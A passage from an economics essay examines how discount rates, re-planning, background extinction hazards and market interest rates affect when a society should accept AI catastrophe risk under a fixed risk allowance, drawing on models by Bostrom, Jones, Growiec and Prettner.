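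Whether that is a problem depends on what the doubt was about. If the planners of 2026 were unsure of a fact, such as how fast the economy would grow, those of 2126 will know more and ought to revise the plan. If the doubt was moral, a century may not resolve it, and each generation may start again with equal odds on the two views. To stick to the original plan, the planners of 2126 would have to give Stern's view about 98% of the weight and Nordhaus's 2%, the shares the two views have in the old plan by then, and they would have no reason of their own to do so.

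If the society returns to equal odds every year, it uses 2.2% of its remaining allowance each year. It then uses 20% of the original allowance in the first decade, just above the planned 19%, but 67% in the first 50 years instead of 59%. Re-planning makes even less difference under the British schedule, because its rate stays the same for 30 years and then falls only a little. Re-planning every year would use 80% in 50 years instead of 77%.

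Revision matters much more when the rate falls steeply at the start. Suppose the benefit from a year's risk is the logarithm of that year's hazard, which makes ε equal to 1. Also suppose the society discounts by a factor of 0.97 a year, roughly a 3% rate, and multiplies everything after the current year by an extra 0.7. A government that always favoured the present year over all later ones would behave roughly like this.

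With log benefits, the best plan gives each year a share of the allowance in proportion to its weight. The current year has a weight of 1, next year 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.679, the year after 0.7 × 0.97² = 0.659, and so on. The weights sum to 1 + 0.679/0.03 = 23.6, so the current year gets 1/23.6, or 4.2%, of the allowance, and next year gets 2.9%. The planned shares for the first ten years total 27%, compared with 26% without the 0.7 factor, so the added impatience barely changes the planned ten-year total.

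When next year arrives, though, it is the current year. Its weight is now 1, so the society again takes 4.2% of what is left, which is 4.1% of the original allowance instead of the planned 2.9%. The same thing happens every year. For a 1% allowance, the yearly hazards are:

| | Original plan | With re-planning every year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.042% | 0.042% |
| Year 2 | 0.029% | 0.041% |
| Year 5 | 0.026% | 0.036% |
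| Year 10 | 0.023% | 0.029% |
| Used after 10 years | 27% | 35% |
| Used after 50 years | 78% | 88% |

After ten years, the society has used 1 − 0.958^10, or 35%, of its allowance, though no one ever planned to use more than 27% in a decade. For about the first 28 years, it takes more risk each year than the original plan allowed, and after that it takes less because so little of the allowance remains.

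Foreseeing the problem doesn't help in this example. Suppose the planners know that their successors will always take 4.2% of whatever remains. With log benefits, leaving 1% more of the allowance raises every later year's hazard by 1%, and the welfare gain is the same whatever share the successors take. The planners' best choice is therefore still 4.2%. Only a rule that binds the successors, such as a law that sets each decade's share in advance, would make a difference. Such a rule might be short-lived, as the American circular was. A new administration withdrew it fifteen months after its publication.

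## When a higher discount rate postpones risk

In the allowance model, a higher discount rate always leads society to take risk earlier. The model assumes that the benefit of a risk arrives in the year society takes it, and it leaves out the future that a catastrophe would destroy. In practice, both the benefits and that future are spread over many years. A higher rate lowers the present value of both, so whether it brings risk forward or postpones it depends on which lies further away.

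Suppose society can take a one-off extinction risk of p today. If it takes the risk and survives, welfare in year t is w₁(t). If it holds back, welfare is w₀(t). The largest p worth accepting is a weighted average, over all future years, of

1 − w₀(t)/w₁(t),

which is the share of year t's welfare that exists only because society took the risk. The weight on each year is e^(−ρt) · w₁(t), so raising pure time preference, ρ, moves weight to the early years. If the share grows over time, a higher rate therefore makes society accept less risk. If the share shrinks, a higher rate makes it accept more.

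For example, a gamble that makes everyone 10% better off forever is worth a risk of up to 9.1% at any discount rate. If the gain lasts only for the first 50 years, the limit is 3.8% at a rate of 1% and 7.2% at 3%. If the gain starts only after 50 years, the limit is 5.7% at 1% and 2.2% at 3%.

Most published models of this trade-off cover a single launch of advanced AI or a single period of using it, and they don't include a total amount of acceptable risk to divide among years.

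### A launch that lengthens lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching now gives people more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

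The largest acceptable risk is 97% without discounting, 44% at a discount rate of 3%, and 32% at 5%. It falls because most of the benefit of the launch comes late. The extra welfare goes to people who would otherwise have died, and they make up none of the population at first, 70% after 50 years and 91% after 100.

Society can also delay the launch while safety research makes it less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after it (1/1400, or 0.07%), and s the rate at which the launch risk p falls. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.

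Waiting one more year costs the lives that a launch would have saved, which is a share m₀ − m₁ of the population. In return, the launch risk falls by s · p. Waiting also postpones the catastrophe by a year if the launch is going to fail, and this is worth p · (m₀ + ρ). The m₀ is there because some of the victims would have died in the meantime anyway, and the ρ because a later loss counts for less. The best moment to launch comes when the cost and the gains of waiting are equal:

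m₀ − m₁ = p · (m₀ + ρ + s).

The risk at time t is p₀ · e^(−st), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/s) · ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

A higher discount rate (ρ) lengthens the delay because the rate appears only in the gains from waiting. With an initial risk of 50%, raising ρ from 0 to 3% lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 15%. Discounting also makes lives saved and lives lost count for less, but it affects both equally, so this effect cancels out.

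### The switch point

Bostrom then supposes that life after the launch is also better, by a factor of q. Waiting now has a further cost, because people spend the year in the worse world. Measured against the value of a whole life after the launch, that cost is (1 − 1/q)(m₁ + ρ), so the condition becomes

m₀ − m₁ + (1 − 1/q)(m₁ + ρ) = p · (m₀ + ρ + s).

The discount rate is now on both sides. An increase in ρ adds to the cost of waiting in proportion to 1 − 1/q and to the gain in proportion to p. A higher rate therefore hastens the launch if 1 − 1/q is greater than p, the risk at the best moment to launch. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the switch point. A higher rate hastens the launch if

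q > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s,

and delays it if q is smaller. With 10% yearly safety progress, the switch point is about 1.23, and it is the same at every discount rate. These are the best delays in years, starting from a 50% risk:

| ρ | q = 1 | q = 1.23 | q = 2 | q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

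Without discounting, the quality of life after the launch barely matters, because the extra centuries of life dominate the result. At a 3% discount rate, that quality changes the best delay by up to seven years.

Extra wealth alone may not be enough to pass the switch point. Suppose η is 2 and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, the figure Jones uses. Even unlimited consumption would then raise yearly welfare by only a sixth, which makes q 1.17. Better health or more freedom could raise q further. The switch point is 3.4 if safety research cuts the risk by 1% a year and 1.04 if it cuts the risk by 50% a year.

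A higher discount rate can bring the best launch date forward and still lower the largest acceptable risk. When life after the launch is twice as good, raising ρ from 0 to 3% brings the best date forward by two and a half years. But if the only choice is to launch now or never, the same change cuts the largest acceptable risk from 99% to 72%.

### What else moves the launch date

In this model, the number of years a person has left affects their preferred launch date more than the discount rate does. With q = 1 and no discounting, someone with ten years left would want to launch after about four months, and someone with 60 years left would wait almost 13 years. Raising the rate to 3% adds one to two years to each wait. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten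 the wait.

The discount rate matters much more if medicine cures ageing before the launch. Waiting would then not reduce life expectancy, and the main reason to launch would be to reach a better life sooner. With q = 2 and death rates already at their post-launch level, the best delay is 47 years with no discounting, 19 years at 1.5% and 14 years at 3%. In Bostrom's fuller models too, people with low discount rates would wait a long time if death rates have already dropped.

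In those models, safety research is fastest just after a launchable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, and it slows down once they have solved the easier problems. At a 3% rate, the best plan is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before launching it.

He also assumes that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. In his central case, doubling a person's discounted lifetime makes it worth about 1.7 times as much. This lengthens the waits somewhat, because a long life afterward then does less to make up for the chance of dying in the launch.

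With a constant discount rate, recalculating every year gives the same launch date, because society always launches once the risk has fallen to the same level. But a government that gives special weight to the present may decide each year to wait until the next, because launching puts people at risk now for benefits that mostly come later. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who hesitates before getting into cold water. An ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the hesitation. This present bias has the opposite effect when the benefits of accepting a risk arrive at once.

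### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to almost every part of this framework. He says it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and measures how well people's lives go while mostly ignoring what they want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for launching, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

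Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for others to roughly cancel out, because old people who love their grandchildren may want a later launch, while young people who love their grandparents may want an earlier one. That argument applies only to concern for people who are already alive, and doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue after them.

Even a modest wish of that kind makes a large difference. With no discounting, a 50% initial risk and q = 1, living people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations could delay the launch from 9 years to almost 20, cutting the risk from 19% to 6%.

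Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of arguing at length for launching fairly soon while leaving himself a way out. If critics call that reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible position.

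Another critic starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the simplest model would accept a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and would give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now. Most people would find this deal abhorrent, but the critic argues that a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, because if that happened there would be no survivors to rebuild.

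Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only which risks would raise life expectancy, and doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same.

The first reply is fair, but in the fuller models it is also optimal to launch at risks that most people would find shocking. If safety research removes only 5% of the risk each year, the optimal launch without discounting comes when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone. At a 3% discount rate, it comes later, when the risk has fallen to 23%. The critic's comparison applies to those numbers too. Jones also treats the two kinds of risk as equivalent, but notes that many people don't, and that accounting for their view could lead to more cautious limits.

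### Growth and mortality in Jones's models

In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the discount rate, ρ, has no effect on how many years a society should use a risky AI. The AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction hazard, h, while it is in use. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all of the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the higher consumption for ever. The value of the future is therefore one year's welfare divided by ρ, however long the society chooses to use the AI. Changing ρ scales the value of every option by the same factor, so the best choice stays the same.

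The society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth g/h years of consumption, where g is the growth rate the AI provides. With h at 1%, that means ten years of consumption, compared with six today. If η is 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to reach that point. That takes 40 years of AI use, with a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, the society stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. With h at 2%, g/h is five, which is already below today's value of six, so the society should never use the AI.

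Jones then considers a one-off gamble that leads either to immediate extinction or to a "singularity" with unlimited consumption from the first day. With η at 2, the singularity immediately raises people to the maximum level of welfare. But if the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, later generations would have come close to that maximum anyway. A successful gamble therefore accounts for 14% of people's welfare at first and a shrinking share later. A more patient society gives more weight to later generations, who gain little from the gamble but would lose all their welfare to extinction, so it accepts less risk.

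The result reverses if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population then grows half a percentage point faster for ever. The share of people who are alive only because of the gamble keeps rising, and a patient society accepts more risk. His formula gives these limits, with η at 2:

| ρ minus the birth rate | Largest acceptable risk, death rate unchanged | Largest acceptable risk, death rate halved |
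|---|---|---|
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 52% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3% | 9.5% | 21% |

The 91% comes from a discount rate so low that, after the cut in mortality, population growth almost cancels out discounting. The future then has close to infinite value, and almost any chance of reaching it is worth taking. The figure should therefore not be taken as typical of patient societies. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is constant and everyone has the same fixed lifespan. Doubling that lifespan doubles the population, and a society with no discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%.

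Both examples also treat additional people as a benefit. A society that cared about average welfare, or only about people already alive, would not count most of that gain.

### Why patient planners pause for longer

Jones mentions that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk can fall no further, but his models don't include this option. Bostrom cites an extension that adds safety progress during a pause. A simple version of the idea shows why a low discount rate favours pausing.

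Take the singularity gamble with η at 2 and no effect on mortality, and let safety research reduce the risk at the rate s. A year of waiting costs the extra consumption that people would have had. This is worth e^(−gt)/7 years of welfare at the ceiling, where g is growth without AI. The gain is p · (s + ρ) times the value of the future, which is 1/ρ years. Setting the two equal gives a best pause of

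t = ln[7p₀(1 + s/ρ)]/(s − g).

If the initial risk is 10%, safety progress is 10% a year and growth is 2%, the best pause is 24 years at a discount rate of 1%, 13 years at 3% and 9 years at 5%. If the initial risk is 1%, a planner who discounts at 1% launches at once, while one who discounts at 0.5% waits five years.

A higher discount rate hastens this launch because the singularity here makes people richer without saving anyone from dying. In Bostrom's simplest case, a higher rate delays the launch. When death rates are the same before and after a launch, Bostrom's switch point is exactly 1, so any improvement in the quality of life is enough for a higher rate to favour launching earlier.

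### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider a planner who can keep economic growth at 1.75% a year or allow an AI takeover that would raise it to between 5% and 40%. They calculate the largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction. They also calculate the earliest acceptable date of extinction if extinction is certain to follow the faster growth at some point.

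Their April 2026 version gives these results for growth of 30%:

| ρ | Immediate risk, η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | Years until extinction, η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% | 267 | 3,567 | 6,551 |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% | 85 | 613 | 1,186 |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% | 42 | 196 | 379 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% | 30 | 118 | 225 |

In every case, a planner who discounts the future more accepts an earlier extinction date, because the benefits of growth come first and extinction comes at the end.

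For immediate risk, the effect of the discount rate depends on η. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, but in their table that holds only when η is 1 or below. When η is 1, the welfare gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening, so the gains are largest in the far future. When η is 2, both paths end up near the same welfare ceiling, so faster growth adds little in the far future, while a catastrophe would still destroy all of that future's welfare. The gap is then widest after one or two decades, because faster growth takes some years to make people richer and the slower economy later catches up. This is why the limit for η = 1.5 rises with the discount rate at first and then levels off.

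The text also misstates a figure from the table. For a ρ of 3% and an η of 1.5, it gives the largest acceptable immediate risk as about 0.0028%, but the table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%, a hundred times higher.

Even the corrected figure is very low, and this seems to come from the units. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and its results fit a starting value of 47,000. That looks like a yearly figure in dollars, not a multiple of subsistence. It makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when η is 1.5, and about 47,000 years of consumption when η is 2. With Jones's value of six years instead, the same model gives much higher limits:

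| ρ | Immediate risk, η = 1.5 | Immediate risk, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 3% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 16% | 8.7% |

A higher discount rate still makes the planner accept more risk. The earliest acceptable extinction date also changes a lot. With an η of 2 and a ρ of 3%, it falls from 379 years to 85.

Growiec and Prettner also study a lasting hazard that rises with growth up to a limit. With η at 1 and 30% growth, the highest limit the planner would accept is 0.4% a year at a ρ of 0.2%, and 2.0% a year at a ρ of 5%. The same increase in ρ cuts the acceptable immediate risk from 88% to 34%. A higher discount rate makes the planner less willing to accept an immediate risk of catastrophe for later growth, but more willing to accept a danger spread over the future.

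### What carries over to an allowance

In these models, society chooses how much risk to accept by weighing it against the benefits. A fixed allowance limits that choice. Suppose a society with a 1% allowance faces Bostrom's launch, with a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress. It has to wait 37 years for the launch risk to fall to 1%, whatever the discount rate. The rate would affect the launch date only if the allowance exceeded the risk at which the society would choose to launch, which is 19% with no discounting and 15% at a 3% rate.

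But the discount rate does change how much people lose under the limit. With q = 1 and no discounting, living people lose 37% of their expected years of life by waiting 37 years instead of nine. At a rate of 3%, they lose 14% of their discounted years, because the centuries they might miss count for little. If life after the launch is twice as good, the loss is 38–39% at either rate. People who discount heavily therefore have less reason to object to a strict limit if AI mainly offers longer lives, but not if it also makes life much better.

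When a society can spread its allowance over many years, it also has to count what a catastrophe would destroy, the continuation value V. A hazard of h in year t costs h · V in that year's terms, and discounting applies to this cost as well as to the benefit b(h). The best plan therefore satisfies

b′(h) = V + μe^(ρt),

where μ is the shadow price of the allowance. In the model without V, the benefit needed to justify a risk rose at the full discount rate. Here only the part above V does, so the hazard falls more slowly and the society keeps more of its allowance for later.

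The benefits of taking a risk may also arrive slowly, since a new system might need decades of trials, factories and training before it improves many lives. If the benefits arrive 40 years after the risk, discounting at rate ρ multiplies their value by e^(−40ρ), while the loss from a catastrophe is immediate and is not discounted.

The table shows how much of a 1% allowance the society uses in the first ten years. It assumes that ε is 1, that doubling a year's hazard adds benefits worth 0.7% of one year's welfare, and that yearly welfare is constant, which makes V equal to 1/ρ years of welfare.

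| ρ | Ignoring V | Counting V | Counting V, with benefits 40 years after the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 3% | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| 5% | 39% | 29% | 7% |

Counting V slows the society's use of the allowance, but a higher rate still hastens it. With a 40-year lag, however, raising the rate from 1% to 3% brings risk forward, while raising it from 3% to 5% postpones risk. The society uses half its allowance in 61 years at 3% and in 74 years at 5%. At 5%, the benefits are discounted so heavily that only very small yearly hazards are worth taking, and these take longer to add up.

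The size of these effects depends on the made-up benefit function. If benefits were much larger relative to what a catastrophe would destroy, the second column would look like the first, and postponement would begin at a higher discount rate.

### Which assumptions decide the direction

| What taking the risk does | Model | Effect of a higher discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthens lives without improving them | Bostrom | Delays the launch and lowers the acceptable risk |
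| Lengthens lives and makes them much better (q above about 1.23) | Bostrom | Hastens the launch, but lowers the acceptable risk if the choice is now or never |
| Brings all growth and all risk at once | Jones | None |
| Gives unlimited consumption at once, η = 2 | Jones | Raises the acceptable risk and, if society can pause, shortens the pause |
| Gives unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, η = 2 | Jones | Lowers the acceptable risk |
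| Speeds up growth, with an immediate risk, η = 1 | *The Economics of p(doom)* | Lowers the acceptable risk |
| Speeds up growth, with an immediate risk, η = 2 | *The Economics of p(doom)* | Raises the acceptable risk |
| Speeds up growth, with certain extinction later | *The Economics of p(doom)* | Makes an earlier extinction acceptable |
| Uses up a small allowance in a single launch | Bostrom's launch with a 1% limit | None |
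| Uses an allowance gradually, with immediate benefits | Allowance model | Hastens risk |
| Uses an allowance gradually, with benefits 40 years later | Allowance model counting V | Hastens risk at low rates and delays it at high ones |

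## Discounting for the extinction risk that the allowance limits

Under the best plan for a fixed allowance, the society weighs each year's risk against V, the welfare that a catastrophe would destroy. V is smaller if something else is likely to end humanity first, so other extinction risks also affect the timing. Analysts usually handle such risks by adding a hazard rate to the discount rate. This works for risks that the society's AI decisions don't change, but not for AI risk itself, because the society would be discounting the future for a danger it is still deciding whether to accept.

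### Risks that AI decisions don't change

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, supplied the standard method for a person who doesn't know when she will die: weight each future year by her chance of being alive. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, extend this method from one person to all of humanity. Suppose that each year humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct and each person has a 1.5% chance of dying from other causes. Someone who cares only about herself discounts at about 1.6% a year and has no reason to treat the two risks differently. A planner for a population of constant size discounts at only 0.1%, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction.

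Stern's 0.1% is a rate of this kind, and it implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. Stern described the danger as one that policy can't influence, such as a meteorite. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. Stern's figure is at least 870 times higher, so nearly all of it would have to come from human activities such as nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI.

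Nuclear war belongs in the background hazard λ as long as using the allowance differently wouldn't change its probability, even though governments can do a lot about it. A planner deciding when to accept AI risk can then add λ to ρ. Stern's figure of 0.1% for λ has a small effect. With ρ at 0.5% and ε at 1, it raises the share of the allowance used in the first decade from 4.9% to 5.8% under the simple depletion formula.

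Background risk matters more if AI could remove it. Suppose humanity faces a constant hazard λ until it launches a very advanced AI system. A safe launch ends all extinction risk for good, and an unsafe one kills everybody. Safety research lowers the launch risk, x, at a rate s. If the only goal is to reach the safe future, waiting another year raises the chance of a safe launch by s · x but costs λ(1 − x), the chance that humanity would have launched safely but dies of something else first. The two balance when

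x = λ/(λ + s).

If the background extinction hazard λ is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls at a rate s of 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes 39 years, during which the chance of extinction from other causes is 3.8%. If λ is 1%, the best time to launch is after 17 years, when the AI risk is 9.1%. The background hazard acts as a discount rate even though the planner has no time preference. The model is crude because it gives no weight to anything people enjoy before the launch and treats every safe future as equally good.

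### The catastrophe term in the British rate

The British government's discount rate includes a term, L, of 1% a year for catastrophic risk. If all of L were extinction risk, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century. A planner who added this 1% to a ρ of 0.5% would use 14% of the allowance in the first decade instead of 4.9%.

The Treasury did not intend L to measure extinction risk alone. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives natural disasters that disrupt a project from outside as an example of what L covers. It says L also contains a small premium for systemic risk, since most projects yield more when people are already well off. Freeman and Groom found that L was supposed to cover existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, but that the share of each was not stated, so a planner can't derive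 an extinction hazard from it.

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it only as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. It would no longer cover individual mortality, and analysts would allow for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits. They also said methods that put a value on keeping options open suit irreversible outcomes such as extinction better than ordinary discounting does. The government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

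The review also covers disasters that people survive, which lower the discount rate. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that permanently halves everyone's consumption. If η is 2, an extra unit of goods is worth four times as much after the disaster as before. The expected value of future goods therefore rises by about 0.3% each year, which lowers the rate by 0.3 percentage points. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction raises it by 0.1 points. Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 points for rare disasters.

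An AI catastrophe could be of either kind, because the allowance covers both extinction and a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. If survivors would be poor, the risk is a reason to give more weight to goods they could still use, such as food stores.

Freeman and Groom would go further for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparation. They recommend a rate of 1.5% for these and 3% for ordinary projects. A benefit 30 years away counts for 64% of its value at 1.5%, compared with 41% at 3%.

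### How the circle arises

If the planner adds the AI hazard, h, to the discount rate along with λ, accepting more AI risk raises the rate. A higher rate shrinks V, which makes a catastrophe look like a smaller loss, so the planner accepts still more risk.

The error is easiest to see in an example without an allowance. If ρ is 1% and λ is 0.1%, the future is worth 1/0.011, or about 91 years of ordinary welfare. Each year, the society can accept a 1% AI hazard in return for benefits worth 0.7 years of welfare. A 1% chance of losing 91 years is an expected loss of 0.91 years, which is more than the benefit, so the society should refuse.

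A planner who expects a 1% AI hazard every year discounts at 2.1% and values the future at only 48 years of ordinary welfare. A year's risk then seems to reduce that value by 0.48 years, and the planner accepts it. If planners in every later year reason the same way, the hazard is 1% a year, as forecast. But a society that accepts the hazard and the benefits every year gets the equivalent of 81 years of ordinary welfare, 10 fewer than if it always refused.

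The planner counted the risks that later people would take but not the benefits they would get in return. With both included, the future is worth 81 years. A 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.81 years, which is still more than 0.7, so a society should refuse even if it expects its successors to be reckless.

Expecting later generations to be reckless can justify taking risks today in one case. If they will run a 1% hazard whatever happens now, and competition will eliminate the benefits, the future is worth only 48 years. Today's planner would then be right to accept the risk, although everyone would be better off under a rule that bound all generations.

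#### What a fixed allowance does to the circle

A fixed allowance rules out any permanent hazard, so under a 1% allowance an AI hazard of 0.1% a year could last only ten years. A planner who permanently adds 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate for this hazard gives welfare in 500 years only 61% of the weight it would otherwise have, even though the allowance keeps the chance that AI has not caused a catastrophe by then at 99% or more. Survival weighting for AI risk can therefore reduce the weight on any future date by at most about 1%.

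The planner could try to be consistent by adding only the plan's own hazard to the discount rate, and recalculating until the hazard in the rate matches the hazard in the plan. With ε at 1, this multiplies the starting hazard by (e^B − 1)/B, compared with a plan whose rate excludes AI risk. For a 1% allowance, the increase is half a percent, which is too small to matter.

This circular effect is stronger when the total risk is large. Discounting for the extinction risk would raise the starting hazard by 31% for a 40% chance of catastrophe, the level from which the AI Futures Project derived its monthly cap, and would more than double it for a 75% chance. A society that accepts a great deal of risk and discounts for it therefore takes that risk noticeably sooner.

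#### Counting the same risk twice

Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to the expected benefits. An analyst can use either adjustment, but not both. Suppose a project will deliver 100 units of welfare in 50 years if humanity survives, and the extinction hazard is 1% a year. The expected benefit is 61 units. An analyst who also discounts those 61 units at 1% for extinction counts the risk twice and gets 37.

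In the allowance problem, the extinction risk counts twice, with opposing effects. The expected loss from the risk, h · V, makes the society more cautious, but adding the risk to the discount rate lowers V. A planner who makes both adjustments therefore assigns a smaller loss to the risk because of the risk itself.

#### One company's background risk

Whether a risk is part of the background depends on who is deciding. For a single company, the danger from its rivals' systems is part of the background, as is the risk of an asteroid strike. Suppose a company thinks its rivals pose a 1% hazard each year and that its own safe system would end that hazard. In the timing model above, it should launch when its own risk falls to 9.1%. If the only background hazard were 0.1% a year, it should wait until its own risk falls to 1%.

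The company's reasoning is sound, but its launch adds to the hazard that its rivals take as given, and they can use the same reasoning to launch sooner. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to limit its own models' risk regardless of what competitors did. The industry as a whole, or a government with authority over it, can't treat this risk as background because its decisions determine the total.

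### Why market interest rates may contain AI risk

A planner who takes the discount rate from financial markets can make this circular argument without explicitly including AI risk. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show that two opposite expectations about AI would both raise long-term interest rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, and when people want to save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

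Chow and colleagues' empirical evidence is about growth. They compare the returns on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each economy's later growth, and find that higher interest rates tended to come before faster growth over 10, 15 and 20 years. The bond data cover only a few decades, so the periods overlap heavily, and they acknowledge that the observations aren't independent. They find a similar link in 89 countries using inflation forecasts. For extinction, they rely mainly on economic theory and on earlier research into how the risk of death affects saving.

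Fear and hope about AI both raise interest rates. That doesn't matter for someone using interest rates to forecast AI, but it does for someone planning when to take AI risk. Investors' expectations depend on the policies they expect governments to follow, and no government has adopted an allowance. If investors expected a 0.3% yearly chance of extinction from AI, a market rate of 2.2% would be 1.9% without it. A society about to limit the total chance of extinction from AI to 1% should use the 1.9% rate, which would cut the first decade's share of the allowance from 20% to 17%.

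The distortion seems small so far. In June 2026, British inflation-linked bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over twenty or thirty. Freeman and Groom's estimate from welfare economics, which includes no AI hazard, is 1.9%. An expected extinction hazard of 1% a year would have pushed yields to nearly 3%, and expected growth of 30% a year would have pushed them far higher. Investors may not expect either outcome, so low yields are weak evidence that the danger is small.

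Official discount rates could come to reflect investors' fears about AI. Freeman and Groom settled on a risk-free rate of 2% partly because bond yields were close to it, and they suggest an early review if the two move far apart. If fears about AI caused the gap, raising the official rate to close it would lead governments to discount for the same risk that the allowance is meant to limit.

Interest rates could also rise because households compete for a share of future AI income. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models a world in which AI takes over work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially before then. An increase from this cause gives no reason to care less about later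 people.

We also can't infer from interest rates how much people would sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. *On the Value of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares two ways of valuing a stream of future welfare. The usual way counts only the expected discounted total, while the other also penalizes uncertainty about that total. Both can fit the same economy at the same interest rate when there is no danger of collapse, but the second implies a much stricter policy when pollution can cause one.

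### Does a higher extinction risk weaken the case for prevention?

Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. When people learn that the danger is greater than they thought, they become more impatient and find long-term investments, including investments in safety, less attractive. Investing less in safety increases the danger, which makes people even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics and other catastrophes.

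For a permanent hazard, the arithmetic supports them. If the hazard is 0.1% a year for ever, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. Cutting the hazard to 0.09% raises that to 1,111 years, a gain of 111. If the hazard is 1%, the expected future is 100 years, and the same cut of 0.01 percentage points adds only one. The table compares this with a cut that lasts ten years, and with a hazard that is high only for a while:

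| Hazard before the cut | Years gained from a permanent cut of 0.01 points | Years gained from the same cut for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year for ever | 111 | 1.0 |
| 1% a year for ever | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% a year for ten years, then 0.1% | 102 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the danger today is as high as in the second, but safety work is worth about as much as in the first. Danger that persists after the work has had its effect is what makes safety work less valuable.

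The argument fails altogether for a one-off risk. Suppose humanity faces a single dangerous launch and, if it survives, a hazard of 0.1% a year, which gives it an expected 1,000 more years. Lowering the launch risk by 0.01 percentage points adds 0.01% of 1,000 years, or about five weeks, to humanity's expected future. The gain is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.99% or from 1% to 0.99%, because the launch risk doesn't affect how long humanity can expect to last if it survives. AI risk under an allowance is closer to this case than to a permanent hazard, since the AI hazard has to fall to zero eventually.

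A larger risk can be a reason to spend more on safety. In Jones's model, safety spending removes a share of the risk, so each dollar removes more risk when the risk is high.

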